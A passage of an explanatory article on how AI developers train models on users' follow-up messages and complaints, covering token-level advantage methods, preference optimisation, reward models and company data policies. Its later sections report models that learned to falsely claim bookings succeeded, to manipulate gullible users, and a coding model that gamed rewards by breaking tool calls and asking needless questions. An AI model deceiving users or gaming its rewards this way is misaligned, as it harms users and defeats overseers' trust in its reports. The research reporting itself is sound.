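Kleine Buening and colleagues compare two probabilities for every token of the assistant's reply. One is the probability the model gives the token in the original conversation. The other is the probability it gives the same token when the prompt also includes the user's next message, labeled as a message from the future. The difference is called the advantage:

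A = ln p(token | conversation, next message) − ln p(token | conversation)

Training makes a token more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

In the hundred-token log, suppose the second reply blames the error on a column stored as text. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the model choose between only two words at that point, "text" and "dates", with a probability of 0.50 each. After reading "wrong again, you useless thing", it would give "text" a probability of only 0.20. Then

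A = ln(0.20 / 0.50) ≈ −0.92

Ordinary fine-tuning would raise the score of the logged word, "text", by 0.50 and lower the score of "dates" by 0.50. Here, because of what the user wrote afterwards, the method multiplies those changes by −0.92, so the score of "text" falls by 0.46 and the score of "dates" rises by 0.46. If the scores moved by exactly those amounts, the probability of "text" would rise to 0.73 with ordinary fine-tuning but fall to 0.29 with this method.

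The loss in this calculation is not computed on the complaint. Training treats the probability that depends on the complaint as a fixed number, so no gradient flows back through the complaint. A developer who inspected the loss mask would find that it selects only the assistant's tokens.

A complaint doesn't necessarily count against the whole reply. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The assistant answers yes but adds a sentence, and the user objects. The method reinforces the "yes" and penalizes the extra words.

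The researchers tested the method on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, the test of explicit instructions. On a random sample of WildChat conversations, the scores rose less, to 50.7% and 84.5%, and results on hard math and coding prompts got slightly worse. The improvements are modest, but they show that raw follow-ups can train a model without anyone rating its replies.

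#### What the insult adds

Only the words "wrong again" are evidence about the formula, but the insult "you useless thing" could also change the advantages. A model that has read the later angry message might apologize more or sound less confident. Training would then make that wording more likely in the original conversation, where the angry message hasn't arrived yet, so the model could learn to apologize before anyone complains. This risk differs from learning a conditional response to abuse, because the abuse is missing from the context in which the model learns the response.

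A developer could measure the insult's contribution by computing the advantages twice, once with "wrong again" alone and once with the full message. Kleine Buening and colleagues found advantages close to zero when the next message was unrelated to the reply, such as a multiplication question after a request for an email. An insult aimed at the assistant is less clearly irrelevant. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method can't by itself distinguish benign feedback from adversarial feedback.

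*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the useful part of a message from the rest. Its system, SLIFT, splits each follow-up into single points and sorts them into requirements of the original task, optional preferences, and points that give no reliable direction for improvement. The system's instructions place a "pure reaction without a requested change" in the last group, which gets no positive update. The model should therefore learn nothing from a bare insult, but if the user writes "column B still contains text, you idiot", it could still learn to check the column.

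With Qwen3-8B as the sorter, 37.7% of the points in a set of real conversations fell into the last group, compared with 25.6% in conversations with simulated users. Those figures don't measure abuse, because they also include unrelated requests and unclear remarks. Sorting whole messages instead of single points lowered another model's IFEval score from 69.7% to 67.9%. This suggests that separating the points helps somewhat, though Li and colleagues didn't test it specifically on insults.

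#### Rejecting the whole reply

Other methods treat the entire reply as bad. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, used conversations from WildFeedback that GPT-4 had labeled for signs of satisfaction. Of 88,920 conversations, 11.96% contained a dissatisfied user and 5.04% a satisfied one. For each reply that had disappointed a user, the model being trained wrote a new one after reading the complaint. The new reply became the "chosen" answer and the logged reply the "rejected" one in direct preference optimization, whose loss is

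loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − ln(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))])

Here p is the model's current probability for a whole reply, p₀ is a frozen reference model's probability for the same reply, and β controls how strongly the comparison counts. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Lowering this loss makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

In the hundred-token log, the rejected text would include all 40 tokens of the second reply, even the polite ones. If the model writes a replacement that is just as polite, the pushes toward and away from politeness should largely cancel. If it responds to the abuse by groveling in the replacement, training moves it toward groveling.

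In the largest test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. More than half of that gain came from a first stage of training on 491 conversations in which a reply improved after a complaint.

### When users complain about a good reply

Developers can also use complaints to train a reward model, which then scores another model's replies. For *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had an AI model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 17% were negative, 1% were positive and 82% expressed no clear opinion. The final dataset contained 186,000 replies, each labeled from 1 (the user explicitly rejected it) to 4 (the user was explicitly satisfied). If a user responded to a reply with "wrong again, you useless thing", that reply would probably get a 1.

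The researchers then used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts from an unrelated dataset. Llama's AlpacaEval score rose from 33.1% to 41.3%. In that stage, Llama trained on none of the WildChat conversations. Users' reactions affected it only through the reward model's scores, so searching its training data for hostile messages would not have revealed those reactions.

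However, some of the negative labels came from people who objected when a model properly refused a harmful request. Peng and colleagues used an AI model to find and correct these labels, and it changed about 572 of them, or 0.3% of the dataset. Without this step, the smaller of their two reward models preferred a proper refusal in only 28.5% of test cases, compared with 90.4% when the labels were corrected. It also preferred helpful answers to harmless requests 97.0% of the time, up from 72.0%, which fits a general bias against refusing.

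This is the clearest evidence that a small number of unjustified complaints can have a large effect. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, since leaving out another cleaning step as well gave 39.7%. The result is also relevant to mistreatment, because the abuse that Zeng and colleagues counted includes users pressing a model for illicit content. If developers treat those users' anger as evidence that the refusal was wrong, they reward the model for giving in.

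Praise can mislead in the same way. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than random requests. In examples they looked at, users praised models for complying with improper requests. Training only on whether users praised or complained, and not on what they said, gave mixed results. With data from LMSYS-Chat-1M, it left Vicuna-7B's MT-Bench score unchanged and lowered its WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3.

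### Learning to manipulate users

A model rewarded in training for pleasing users may find ways to do so that harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds with simulated users, whose feedback resembled a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In each round, the conversations with the best feedback became positive examples and those with the worst became negative ones.

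In one setting, a user asked the model to book a restaurant or a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of booking.

A person who rages at an honest "I couldn't do it" sends the same signal as the simulated users, though those users weren't abusive. The assistant in the hundred-token log asks for the error message because it doesn't yet know what is wrong. If users punish that answer more than a confident false one, training on their feedback pushes the model toward the false one.

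In another setting, users talked about personal problems, and only some of them rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior. The model also received notes about each user's character. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to target the users who rewarded harmful encouragement and behaved properly with the rest. In one example, a chef named Mateo asked for help with his anger. When the notes described him as independent, the trained model praised his courage and offered to look for the causes. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

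Common safeguards worked poorly. Adding safety examples until they made up 75% of the training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Filtering out bad conversations with another model could stop the false claims about bookings, but the trained model then steered users away from booking more often, which was harder to detect. Standard tests for toxicity and excessive agreement with users often did not detect the problem.

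The study shows that feedback from a small group can teach a model to treat that group differently. It doesn't show how often this happens with real users, because the researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable and gave the model notes that helped identify them. A model might similarly learn to placate users who anger easily, but the experiment didn't test this.

#### A product that trains on users' reactions

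At least one company, the programming tool maker Cursor, uses reactions from real users in this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) says the company turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and can release an updated version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the rate of dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. The post doesn't specify whether an angry message itself lowers the reward or only counts in this comparison.

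Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. At first, Cursor left examples with broken tool calls out of training, so the model began making them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later the model put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards. An assistant that loses points when users get angry could likewise become more evasive, which might reduce complaints without making it more helpful.

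### What companies disclose about training on chats

Outsiders can learn whether a company may train on its users' conversations, but usually not how. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues examined 28 documents, including privacy policies and help pages, from six US developers. Most of the documents date from May 2025, but the study also accounts for a change Anthropic made in September 2025. In the table, "Not specified" means that the documents didn't address the point or were ambiguous.

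| Practice in 2025 | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | not specified | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Offers a way to opt out | not specified | yes | yes | not specified | yes | yes |
| Trains on user feedback | not specified | yes | yes | not specified | not specified | not specified |
| Keeps chats indefinitely instead of deleting them periodically | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |

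Amazon's written policies didn't address the question, but its chatbot displayed a notice that the company might use conversations to improve its AI models. King and colleagues therefore conclude that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. Business customers were typically exempt. OpenAI and Google also offered temporary chats that they didn't use for training. Even the companies that periodically delete chats appear to keep some data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

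Only Anthropic and Google clearly stated that they trained on user feedback. The other four companies may have done so without mentioning it. It's also unclear whether "feedback" means only ratings or includes angry messages.

Microsoft reported removing names, phone numbers, addresses and other personal details from conversations before training on them. This would probably leave insults such as "you useless thing" in the log. Google and OpenAI mentioned human reviewers, whose judgments could influence which replies a model learns.

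King and colleagues' comparison doesn't cover at which stage of training companies use chats or which tokens count toward the loss, and the policy passages they quote don't specify either. A promise to "improve" a model could mean masked fine-tuning, mid-training on every token, or training a reward model on complaints. The policies also change often, and several changed during the study. Someone who wants to keep an angry message out of training can opt out where a company allows it, but can't tell from these passages how the message would affect the model if it were used.
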